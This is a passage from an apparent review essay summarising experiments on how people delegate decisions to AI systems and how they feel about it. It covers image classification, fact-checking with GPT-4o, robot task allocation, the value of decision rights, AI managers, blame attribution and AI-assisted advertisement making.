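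The researchers had set the AI's threshold in advance, and people made the decision on each image they received but had no say in which images those were. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that people lose control this way. They also suggest that the AI might be less like a boss than "an assistant who swipes away distractions from the real work".

Their experiment can't show which description is more accurate, because the researchers assembled the AI-delegation results afterwards and no participant ever received an assignment from an AI. An advantage of this method is that people in both groups worked under identical conditions, so the gain must come from how the images were divided. But someone who receives only the images that were too hard for an AI might tire, get discouraged or concentrate harder, and pairing people with an AI after the fact can't reveal this.

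The arrangement may be unacceptable in some fields, however well it performs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) gives critical medical decisions, and perhaps legal ones, as examples of decisions that culture and ethics require a human to make.

### Receiving work from an AI

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people work that an AI had selected for them and asked how they liked it. The 196 participants each classified 20 distorted images into 16 categories, such as airplane, bear and boat.

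The AI had two parts. One classified the image, and the other, trained on earlier participants' answers, predicted whether a person would classify it correctly. The image went to a human if the second part was more confident that a person would be right than the first part was in its own answer. Fügener and colleagues' rule had used one general figure for human accuracy, whereas this one took account of which images people were good at classifying.

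One group knew that an AI had passed them the images. A second group received images that the AI had selected in the same way, but didn't know an AI was involved. A control group classified images drawn at random.

| | Told about the AI | Not told | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

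The AI would have been right about only 60 per cent of the images it handed over. Human and AI together were right about 80.0 per cent of all the images, compared with 75.8 per cent for the AI alone. Judging by these figures, roughly one image in six went to a person.

Knowing that an AI had assigned the images made no detectable difference to accuracy or satisfaction. People seem to have enjoyed the work more because the images suited them. Their higher accuracy doesn't mean they became more skilled, since they classified different images from the control group.

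Hemmer and colleagues conclude that people's greater confidence in their own ability made them more accurate and more satisfied. This is uncertain because participants rated their confidence after classifying the images, so doing well may have made them more confident instead. Also, one of the three satisfaction questions asked about participants' own performance.

The result might not hold in a job where the AI hands over only the cases it can't settle. A loan officer who received only the files with ambiguous data would probably make more mistakes than before and might enjoy her work less. Hemmer and colleagues' task also took about ten minutes, and participants couldn't send an image back. The researchers didn't ask participants how much control they felt they had. Their experiment shows that people can be content with work an AI has selected, but not whether they keep their autonomy.

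### Information that helps people delegate

If people delegate badly because they misjudge their own chances of success, better information might help them. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 participants to judge whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, using only each person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Participants first decided whether to delegate each of 12 cases to an AI, and later classified all 12 themselves.

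One group could look up how income varied with each attribute, for example what share of people in an occupation earned more than $50,000. Another could look up how accurate the AI was for people with each attribute. A third could look up both, and a control group saw neither.

Either kind of information alone raised the combined accuracy of human and AI by 1.7 or 2.5 points over the control group, and neither gain was statistically significant. Both together raised it by a statistically significant 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the data on incomes helped people judge their own chances of being right, that the accuracy figures helped them judge the AI's, and that good delegation requires comparing the two. This fits the example of the loan officer with a 60 per cent chance of being right. It may also explain why feedback after each image hadn't helped Fügener and colleagues'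 participants, who saw whether each answer was right but got no summary of where they or the AI did well.

The group with both kinds of information didn't delegate significantly more cases than the control group, so delegating more to a more accurate AI can't explain the gain. This group found the task more mentally demanding.

The information people saw also affected how much they delegated. Those who saw only the accuracy figures delegated, on average, almost two more of the 12 cases than those who saw only the data on incomes, although everyone had the same right to delegate. A manager who decides what appears on a loan officer's screen can therefore considerably change how much the officer delegates, even if the choice formally remains the officer's.

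### How people weigh an AI's prediction

In the experiments so far, people didn't see the AI's answer before deciding, although most decision support shows it to them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared the two arrangements in one fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, latest version August 2026).

Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a $20 prize. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading language model when the experiment took place in 2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true" as its next word. They then *calibrated* these figures against the known answers, so that about 70 per cent of the statements rated 0.7 were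 true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people assessed 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers measured how often people were right at each probability. They could use this curve to predict the accuracy of any policy that lets the AI decide some cases and shows people more or less of its prediction in the others. This method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. In the second stage, about 2,000 other people tried out five policies, and each policy's predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of its actual accuracy.

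People in the first stage were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone (73.3 per cent). But they did well and badly in different places:

| Probability of "true" shown | Accuracy if people simply followed the AI | Estimated accuracy of people's own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

When the AI was unsure, people added something by doing their own research. When it was confident, they overruled it too often.

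Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to people's overconfidence in their own information rather than to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, whereas correcting people's neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1. As with the images, people were worse at judging themselves than at judging the AI. Professionals may differ. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists neglected the AI's predictions but weren't overconfident in their own.

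The experiment also tested Athey and colleagues' prediction that people work less when the AI is better informed. People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. This drop in effort reduced accuracy so little that it was best to show people the AI's exact probability, although in theory such a drop could justify showing a vaguer prediction to keep them working.

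### Selective automation

*Selective automation* means that the AI decides the cases on which it is confident and people decide the rest. For GPT-4o, the best policy was to let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and to send the other statements to people with the probability displayed. Just under half of the statements went to people. The second stage gave these results:

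| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

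The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people added some accuracy. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide every case with the AI's help, so taking the confident cases away from them helped too.

Once the AI had decided those cases, showing people its predictions on the rest added only 0.2 points, a statistically insignificant gain. The AI hands over statements when its predicted probability is near 0.5, and a fact-checker learns little from a prediction of 0.55. People and the AI both improved the result, mainly by judging different statements.

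Assistance matters more when a person has to decide every case, as a law or a company's policy might require. In that situation, seeing the AI's probability raised accuracy by 3.5 points. A display with three levels, similar to the German banks' traffic light, worked as well as the exact probability.

These results offer little support for the idea that people and AI do better by exchanging views, at least if they exchange only probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a formula using both the AI's probability and people's own ratings would have reached 75.3 per cent, hardly more than selective automation achieved. They didn't test whether people would have gained more from arguing with the AI about the evidence.

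With a more accurate AI, the best policy sends fewer decisions to people. Agarwal and colleagues used the 2024 response curve to estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4 per cent of statements correctly. The best policy would send only 13.9 per cent of statements to people and raise accuracy by just 0.4 points. If people decided every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would be 83.0 per cent, and the shortfall from the best policy would grow to nearly 4 points.

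This can happen without anyone being bad at fact-checking. Most of the statements that Sol would still hand over lie near the edge of the range in which people do better, where their advantage is small. Even the gain of 0.4 points is uncertain, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't run the experiment again with people using Sol. The researchers also checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, and the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

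### Can a language model's confidence guide delegation?

The AI's rule in the image experiment worked because the classifier's score helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to hand over. The model also needs to give higher confidence to correct predictions than to incorrect ones, an ability that *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calls metacognitive sensitivity. The theoretical model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) predicts that a less accurate AI can lead to better joint decisions than a more accurate one if its metacognitive sensitivity is higher.

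Researchers mainly get a confidence figure from a language model by reading off the probabilities it gives to possible next words or by asking it how confident it is. Using GPT-4o's next-word probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues classified 73.3 per cent of statements correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent when they asked the same model to state a probability. The lower figure was barely better than calling every statement true. Stated confidence is often all that is available, though, because next-word probabilities are hard to obtain from recent reasoning models. These models also tend to state round numbers, which makes it harder to separate cases with similar confidence.

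Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a rule very similar to Fügener and colleagues' with GPT-5-mini, a smaller language model. Their questions included tests of general knowledge, long-document comprehension and deception detection. The model answered each question 20 times and gave a confidence estimate each time. The researchers averaged and calibrated the estimates, and used a human answer instead of the model's when the result was too low.

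The model alone answered 68.9 per cent of the test questions correctly, and the majority answer of a few people was correct on 49.9 per cent. The best combination reached 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, compared with a gain of 10 points for the image classifier.

Two of the three conditions for useful delegation were largely missing. There was little complementarity, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The model's confidence also couldn't be used to identify those questions, because it was distributed much the same way for right and wrong answers.

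The questions on which the model was least confident were hard for both people and the model. People answered 28.4 per cent of them correctly, compared with 37.7 per cent for the model, so handing them all to people would have made the results worse. When people could see the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and did not do significantly better when the suggestions were wrong.

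Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public, and experts might have done better on the questions the model was uncertain about. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and competed alongside 16 AI agents. The agents used older language models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one part of the quiz, the first player to buzz answered immediately. A team could let an AI buzz on its own or mute it for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90 per cent confidence, but the answer was Christ, and its team muted it at once.

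Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI partners active. They achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. These experts delegated much better than the people in the image experiment, but they also had an easier choice. They could watch an AI for a while before deciding whether to trust it at all, whereas the people classifying images had to decide case by case.

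In this game, the humans were also better at judging when to answer. They were wrong on 20.0 per cent of their buzzes, compared with 29.4 per cent for the AI agents. In another part of the quiz, teams wrote down an answer and then saw the answers of two AI agents with their confidence. When the humans and an AI disagreed, choosing between their answers by the AI's confidence worked little better than chance. An agent could also mislead a team by confirming its wrong answer. When this happened and the other agent was correct, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

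Gor and colleagues used questions written to exploit the weaknesses of both humans and AI, so the models' confidence might be more useful on ordinary questions. Even so, these experiments give an organisation good reason to test a language model's stated confidence before relying on it. Agarwal and colleagues got useful sorting from calibrated probabilities, but they had thousands of statements with known answers to calibrate against. Xu and colleagues also calibrated, but it didn't help enough. A bank would need to check, on past loans with known outcomes, both whether low confidence marks the applications that the AI tends to get wrong and whether the bank's officers do better on those. None of these experiments repeats the image study with a leading model of late 2026.

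People's own confidence isn't a reliable guide to the quality of AI-assisted work either. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who had felt more comfortable beforehand about delegating to AI were much more confident in the result and more satisfied with their use of AI, but their work was no more complete or valid than anyone else's. A novice who distrusted AI was uncomfortable having to rely on its judgement without knowing enough to check it.

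## Laboratory experiments on control, satisfaction and responsibility

The image-classification experiments could not show whether people classified too many images themselves because they wanted to stay in control or because they misjudged their own accuracy. Other researchers have varied how much control people had and recorded how satisfied they were, or estimated what people would give up to keep control.

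The results seem to conflict. People in a robotics laboratory were most satisfied when a robot divided the work, but people in an economics laboratory passed up money to keep the right to decide. Both experiments varied actual control, meaning the rights a person had. Neither included a direct question about felt control, and a person can be satisfied with an arrangement without feeling in control of it.

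### A robot that divides the work

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, wanted to know how much say factory workers should have over the division of work when a robot joins their team. They set up a small imitation factory in a university laboratory, where each of 24 participants worked with a wheeled research robot called the PR2 and a human assistant played by one of the researchers.

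The team had to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit involved two jobs, fetching it (which included checking its contents) and building it, so there were 16 jobs in total. The participant and the assistant could do both, but the robot could only fetch. There were two places to fetch and two to build, so if all three went to fetch at once, one had to wait. The team also had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

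Every participant tried three arrangements, in varying order:

- **Manual:** the participant assigned all 16 jobs, writing the list on paper.
- **Shared:** the participant chose their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- **Autonomous:** the robot assigned every job.

The robot planned with Tercio, an algorithm that finds near-optimal schedules within seconds. The three arrangements differed only in who divided the work. In all of them, Tercio put the jobs in order and set their start times, so participants never controlled the whole schedule, even in the manual arrangement.

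| Who divided the work | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

Assembly took about a minute less with the robot's plans than with the participants' own, but most of the difference in total time came from planning, which took people more than five minutes on average.

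In Gombolay and colleagues' experiment, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign them all. They were also more satisfied with the team's performance when the robot was in charge, although nobody had told them their times. The researchers had instead expected participants to prefer complete control to none, and to like the shared arrangement best because they could pick the jobs they enjoyed and leave the rest to the robot.

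One participant wrote that planning for three "was a headache for me". Another objected that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Some participants wanted an arrangement that the experiment didn't include, in which the robot would assign the jobs but a person who was bored or overwhelmed could override it.

The questionnaires covered trust, respect, productivity and satisfaction, but not felt control. Participants may have felt powerless under the robot's plan but liked it anyway, or felt in control because they could concentrate on building.

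When participants had a say, they took on too much, giving themselves 11 to 12 per cent more work than the robot would have given them. Gombolay and colleagues suggest as an explanation the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long others will need. This may not be the whole reason, because participants had a list of how long each team member took to do each job. They may also have doubted the robot, or thought that a leader should do more than the others.

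### The same team with a human co-leader

To test whether people react this way to any co-leader, Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a person in the robot's place. The co-leader pretended to plan with pen and paper while Tercio made the real schedule, and worked at the robot's slow pace of two minutes per kit. The researchers told participants that the co-leader was taking extra time to check the parts.

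Participants again rated the team's performance highest when the co-leader assigned everything. But unlike in the robot experiment, the division of authority did not detectably affect whether they wanted to work with the co-leader again. They felt more liked, appreciated and understood by the human co-leader than the earlier participants had felt by the robot.

Having authority improved people's opinion of the robot more than it improved their opinion of the human. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted this, because people don't expect a robot to be able to plan. If surprise was part of the reason, the preference for a robot in charge could weaken as people get used to robots that can plan.

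The overwork also depended on the partner. With a robot co-leader, participants in the shared arrangement took on about 12 per cent more work than Tercio would have assigned them, and with a human co-leader about 11 per cent less. The comparison between robot and human is weaker evidence than the comparison between arrangements, because the human version took place later, with different participants.

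### What the Lego experiment leaves open

The participants in the robot experiment were volunteers from around a campus, with an average age of 27. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that robots weren't threatening the participants' livelihoods and that each session lasted only 90 minutes. A factory worker who gets her tasks from a robot every day for years might start to mind, or might develop strong preferences among the tasks. Each participant also planned by hand only once, and might have become faster with practice.

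The robot planned unusually well because it had a near-optimal algorithm and accurate timings for every worker. Such timings may not be available in a factory where parts arrive late and people fall ill. A worker there might also know things about the day's conditions that the algorithm doesn't account for. Gombolay and colleagues mention that experienced operators in aircraft-carrier crews sometimes planned better than an optimising program.

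The experiment also changed two things at once, because when the robot took over the division of work, participants both lost authority and were spared several minutes of tedious planning. They may have been glad to avoid the planning and indifferent to losing the authority. A study could separate the two effects by giving everyone the same finished plan and letting only half of them change it.

### What the right to decide is worth

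People often want to decide because they expect to decide well, but they may also value deciding for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tries to measure this second value by comparing what a person demands before giving up a decision with what the same outcomes are worth to her when no decision is involved.

In the first part of the experiment, a principal and an agent, both human, have a project to carry out. Whoever holds the right to decide chooses among the options and sets the effort, and more effort makes success more likely. The principal holds this right at first. She names the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand it over, and the right passes only if the agent's chosen effort reaches that minimum. She therefore has an incentive to name the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the right and handing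 it over.

In the second part, she puts a price on two lotteries. One matches the chances and payoffs of keeping the right to decide, and the other matches those of handing it over at her stated minimum. If she cares only about outcomes, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her.

Suppose the principal has a 60 per cent chance of winning $100 if she decides herself, ignoring the cost of effort, and will let the agent decide only if the chance is then at least 70 per cent. If she later values each lottery at its average winnings, the two are worth $60 and $70 to her. She was therefore willing to give up $10, or about 17 per cent of the $60, to stay in charge. Bartling and colleagues also found an average gap of about 17 per cent, and a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

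A value of that size would change who should have authority in the economic model of the bank and its loan officer. When the AI found the right project 90 per cent of the time, the bank gained 0.063 by giving it authority. The officer's payoff with authority was about 0.60. If she valued the right to decide at 17 per cent of that, the bank would have to pay her about 0.10 for losing it, which is more than it gained, so it would do better to leave her in charge. This estimate is rough, since people may value control over a career differently from control over a small gamble.

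The method measures the monetary value people place on actual control, not how much control they feel they have. The other party was also a person, and people might mind less, or more, if a machine made the decision. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira et al., 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives for valuing control: independence from others, power over others, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. This gives some reason to think that a machine would be no easier to accept, since someone who wants the result to depend on her own efforts loses that whether a colleague or an AI decides for her.

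### A small power to adjust

People often stop using an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it still forecasts better than they do. But they will give up most of their control over a forecast if they can keep a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid participants for accurate forecasts, such as how students had ranked on a standardised test. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect.

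About a third of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. Those who could adjust the forecasts also made better ones, because more of them used the model and it was more accurate than they were.

In a further study, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, and about as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two points as when they could adjust them by up to ten. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but don't especially want more. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process.

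With a two-point limit on a hundred-point scale, the model determines nearly all of the result, so the user's satisfaction may come mostly from feeling in control. This is useful to an organisation that wants its staff to follow a good algorithm, but it also makes it easy to give people only the appearance of control. For example, if a bank let its loan officers move a credit score by two points, they might accept the system more readily even though they would have almost no influence on its decisions.

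### Why the results differ

Differences in workload may explain part of the conflict. Participants in the Lego experiment had to divide 16 jobs among three workers before they could start, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could adjust a forecast or leave it alone. People may like being able to intervene much more than they like having to plan, which would also explain why some of the Lego builders asked for the right to override the robot.

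The experiments also differed in which decisions people could lose. Gombolay and colleagues varied who divided the work, but every participant still fetched and built Lego kits, and so kept much of the self-reliance that people may value. In the other experiments, people could lose the decision itself. People in an image-classification experiment likewise enjoyed work that an AI had selected for them, and they still made the decision on each image. A loan officer might accept software that chooses which applications she reviews, but resent it if the software also decided whether to approve them.

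Bartling's and Dietvorst's participants had money at stake, while little depended on how quickly a Lego model was assembled. Higher stakes might make people want to decide for themselves, or want the best available decision-maker, whoever that is.

Identity is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Gombolay and colleagues point out that workers often draw a sense of identity and security from their jobs, but participants don't come to identify with a Lego planning task in an hour and a half. A loan officer who has judged borrowers for twenty years may regard that judgement as her profession. Taking it away would be a much greater loss to her than losing the planning task is to a participant, even if it saved her time.

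Trust also matters. The Lego builders had a robot whose plans worked, whereas Dietvorst's forecasters knew that their model made errors. People who doubt a partner may try to take control even when this makes the result worse. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) reports something like this in a virtual-reality game. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings, and each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the view.

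In ten teams, all three members were new to the task. In another twelve, the third member was "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was actually a human experimenter who knew the task well, but the teams with Alice passed through fewer rings. Their other two members talked less and moved the controls more often than people in the teams without Alice, although Alice acted about as often as a person in the same role.

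Qin and colleagues interpret the extra movements as attempts to compensate for Alice's supposed shortcomings. The participants steered worse despite acting more, so their extra effort to take control didn't give them more control. Their opinion of Alice improved over time, but their teams remained behind the all-human teams. The researchers didn't assign people at random but ran all the all-human teams before the Alice teams, and Alice may have differed from an ordinary participant in more than the label.

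No experiment here isolates the effect of burden, stakes, identity or trust, so all four could contribute. The evidence is most consistent with people wanting a say in decisions that matter to them, as long as giving input is optional and takes little effort.

### Generative AI and motivation

Felt control can also rise while people become less interested in their work. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people who did writing and brainstorming tasks. Those who worked with generative AI did better on the task, but the advantage disappeared when they then did another task alone.

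When people moved from working with the AI to working alone, they reported feeling more in control. They also had more actual control, since the AI was no longer contributing to the work. But their *intrinsic motivation*, meaning their interest in the task itself, fell, and they were more bored.

The experiments show that an organisation can't judge employees' motivation by how much control they feel. An employee who uses AI for half her tasks might report plenty of control over the other half and still find them tedious. The experiments don't show that AI makes people less motivated in general. A task done alone may seem dull just because it follows an easier one, and the effect might fade within an hour.

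### An AI that takes the initiative

In *The New Social Image*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) tested how people see a team leader whose AI makes proposals without being told to. They filmed four versions of an office meeting in which a talking device called TAI sat on the table in front of the leader.

TAI was either competent or incompetent, and it either spoke only when the leader addressed it or often joined in unprompted. For example, when the leader asked about holiday plans, the competent and talkative TAI immediately proposed that everyone mark their dates in a shared digital calendar. The incompetent and quiet TAI waited to be asked and then suggested that everyone email the leader.

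Fifty people watched all four videos. Half of them, who had supervisory jobs, imagined being the leader. The others, who reported to a supervisor, imagined being team members. The would-be leaders gave these average ratings:

| TAI in the video | Leader's autonomy (1 to 5) | TAI as a superior (1 to 7) | TAI as a teammate (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent, quiet | 3.76 | 1.56 | 4.28 |
| Incompetent, talkative | 3.73 | 2.12 | 3.20 |
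| Competent, quiet | 3.71 | 2.28 | 5.44 |
| Competent, talkative | 2.44 | 5.20 | 2.96 |

Neither TAI's competence nor its talkativeness alone had much effect on how much autonomy people thought the leader had, but together they reduced it sharply. One participant said the leader had become "TAI's assistant". No video gave TAI any formal authority, so the difference was in how much control participants imagined the leader would have. The leader's actual influence may have shrunk too, since an AI that answers every question first leaves the leader little to decide.

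The AI that behaved most like a competent peer was the one people were least inclined to call a teammate. They preferred a competent TAI that waited for the leader to ask. The talkative TAI also interrupted, and participants called it bossy and annoying, so their preference doesn't mean that people reject all initiative. In an earlier experiment that Ghosh and colleagues describe, people favoured a robot that guessed what they needed and let them confirm it over one that acted on its guess and one that made no guess.

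A useful AI can also make colleagues think somewhat less of its user. Would-be leaders felt more positive about the situation when TAI was competent, but would-be team members felt less positive. One team member wrote that the leader "doesn't seem to have many ideas or solutions himself". A manager might therefore be content with an AI assistant without realising that it makes her look weaker to her staff.

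The participants reacted to scripted videos, and none of them worked with an AI in the experiment. People who use one every day may learn to ignore its interruptions or may switch them off.

### Who gets the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that when something goes wrong, people hold a human paired with an AI more responsible than a human paired with another human. People might be expected to blame the AI instead if they think it has taken over.

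In four experiments, a total of 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was a human, and the other was either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation then found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two using a slider from 0 to 100.

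| Error | Whose responsibility | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first study) | Participant's own | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified finances | Another person's | about 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another person's | 65 | 54 |
| Loans too large to repay | Participant's own | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination (last study) | Another person's | 64 | 55 |
| Discrimination (last study) | Participant's own | 56 | 45 |

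People paired with a colleague in the story assigned themselves less than half of the responsibility. People paired with an AI assigned themselves more, and in two of the three comparisons they took on more than half. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as constrained by its instructions, and therefore see the human as the one who could have acted otherwise. Participants in one study did rate the human as much more autonomous than an AI partner, and this difference statistically accounted for somewhat less than half of the effect. But they gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgement they had already made. People's beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had didn't explain the effect.

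The stories did not say who had the right to decide or overrule, so people based these judgements on the control they assumed the human had. A real loan officer might have little control and still get most of the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations record who can override the system and which recommendations are mandatory, so that responsibility matches actual control.

Participants also couldn't use the slider to assign responsibility to anyone else, such as the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. Given those options, they might have blamed the officer less. They were also judging an imagined case, and it's uncertain whether they would accept the blame in a real one.

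The video experiment seems to point the other way. Would-be team members rated the leader's sense of accountability at 5.37 out of 7 with a competent and quiet TAI, and at 4.16 with a competent and talkative one. Both results could hold if people blame whoever appears to have been free to choose, since an AI that dominates a meeting looks freer than a loan system that merely processes applications. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI has broad authority. However, the video experiment measured a sense of duty at work, which isn't the same as blame for an error.

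In another experiment, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played cooperation games in groups, some of which included a teammate labelled as an AI. Participants with an "AI" teammate found it trustworthy and fair, and thought it had contributed to the group's success. But they saw it as closer to a tool than a teammate, and most wouldn't blame it for failures.

### AI as manager and AI as follower

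Experiments that explicitly present an AI as a manager have so far given it less to do than the robot in the Lego experiment, which had real authority over the division of work. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), teams solved a task over chat and had to agree on an answer. The researchers randomly gave each team a human manager, an AI manager or no manager. The manager's job was to choose the best player, who received an extra £0.50. In teams without a manager, the players' ratings of one another decided who got the bonus.

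The manager didn't assign jobs or approve the answer, so the teams kept control of the task. The experiment therefore tests how people react to an AI that judges them more than how they work under its direction. Participants showed the same gender biases towards AI managers as towards human ones.

In a follow-up, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants rated AI managers' fairness, competence, trustworthiness and leadership before and after the award. They believed that the AI had assessed their performance, but the researchers had picked the winner at random. This makes the reactions easier to compare, since no manager could judge better than another, but it also means that the experiment can't show whether a good AI manager would win people over. Competing for fifty pence is also different from having your pay and shifts depend on software.

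In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six human teams and also AI agents built on language models. The leader directed three followers at a time in puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine. The clues were scattered among the team, so the leader had to question the followers before making the final decision.

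People who led the AI agents well usually led humans well too. After allowing for measurement error, the correlation between the two scores was 0.81. Good leaders of either AI agents or humans asked more questions and took more turns in the conversation, but they didn't use more words. The leader always made the final decision, so the differences arose from how people used the same authority. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, compared with 10 per cent for those one standard deviation below.

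Leaders who overrated their own performance were somewhat more willing to take charge, whether of humans (a correlation of 0.27) or of AI agents (0.29). Letting employees choose how much authority to keep over an AI would probably satisfy more of them, but it might also leave more decisions to people who overestimate their own judgement.

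## Field experiments and pooled results

In the laboratory experiments on delegation, people and AI divided up single decisions. Some field experiments let them divide up a whole piece of work, such as designing an advertisement or a new product.

### Advertisements made with an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people a human or an AI partner and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could write text, choose a picture or create one with an image generator on a shared screen, and they talked in a chat panel. The AI was GPT-4o, which Agarwal and colleagues also used in their fact-checking experiment.

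The teams made 11,024 advertisements. People with an AI partner made an average of 5.8 each, 50 per cent more than the 3.9 made by people with a human partner. But human pairs averaged 7.6 between them, so a team of one person and an AI produced about a quarter less than a team of two people.

The experiment had no participants working alone, so it can't show how much the AI added. If one person could have made 5.8 advertisements without help, the AI didn't increase the number made, and the figures show only that a second human adds less than the first. The rules may also have slowed the human pairs, because both members had to confirm each advertisement, while a person with an AI partner could submit one without anyone else's agreement.

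Another 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Advertisements made with an AI scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images than those made without one, and raters said they were equally likely to click on either kind. The text also varied less among teams that worked with an AI.

In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X. The advertisements drew 7,546 clicks from nearly 5 million views. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in cost per click, in the share of views that led to a click, or in how long people spent reading the report. Advertisements with better text did get more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate that the AI teams' advantage in text raised their click rate by about 1 per cent. Since only 0.14 per cent of views led to a click, that amounts to one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views.

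### Who did what

The software recorded every message and edit. People sent 56 per cent more messages to an AI partner than to a human one, and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. Ju and Aral measured delegation as the share of the text that the partner typed. AI partners typed 58 per cent. In human pairs the share has to average 50 per cent, since each member is the other's partner.

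Messages to the AI were mostly about the task. A typical one asked for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk, and the AI produced it. Human pairs apologised for fetching coffee and debated whether blue or green would look better. The share of their messages about the task fell from 41 per cent in the first third of the session to 31 per cent in the last, while in the AI teams it stayed at about 55 per cent.

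People also seem to have handed more of the writing to the AI as they learned what it could do. The AI's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the three minutes after someone first praised its work. Praise had no such effect between humans. People who recognised that their partner was an AI kept about three-quarters of the text it contributed.

This looks more like giving orders than working with a peer, but Ju and Aral had built part of that relationship into the experiment. Only the human could submit an advertisement, and they instructed the AI to ask for confirmation before each action, so the human had decision authority from the start. Within those limits, the human usually decided who did what as the session went on, although the AI could make suggestions and ask the human to do a task. People might have behaved differently with an AI that edited first and explained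 afterwards.

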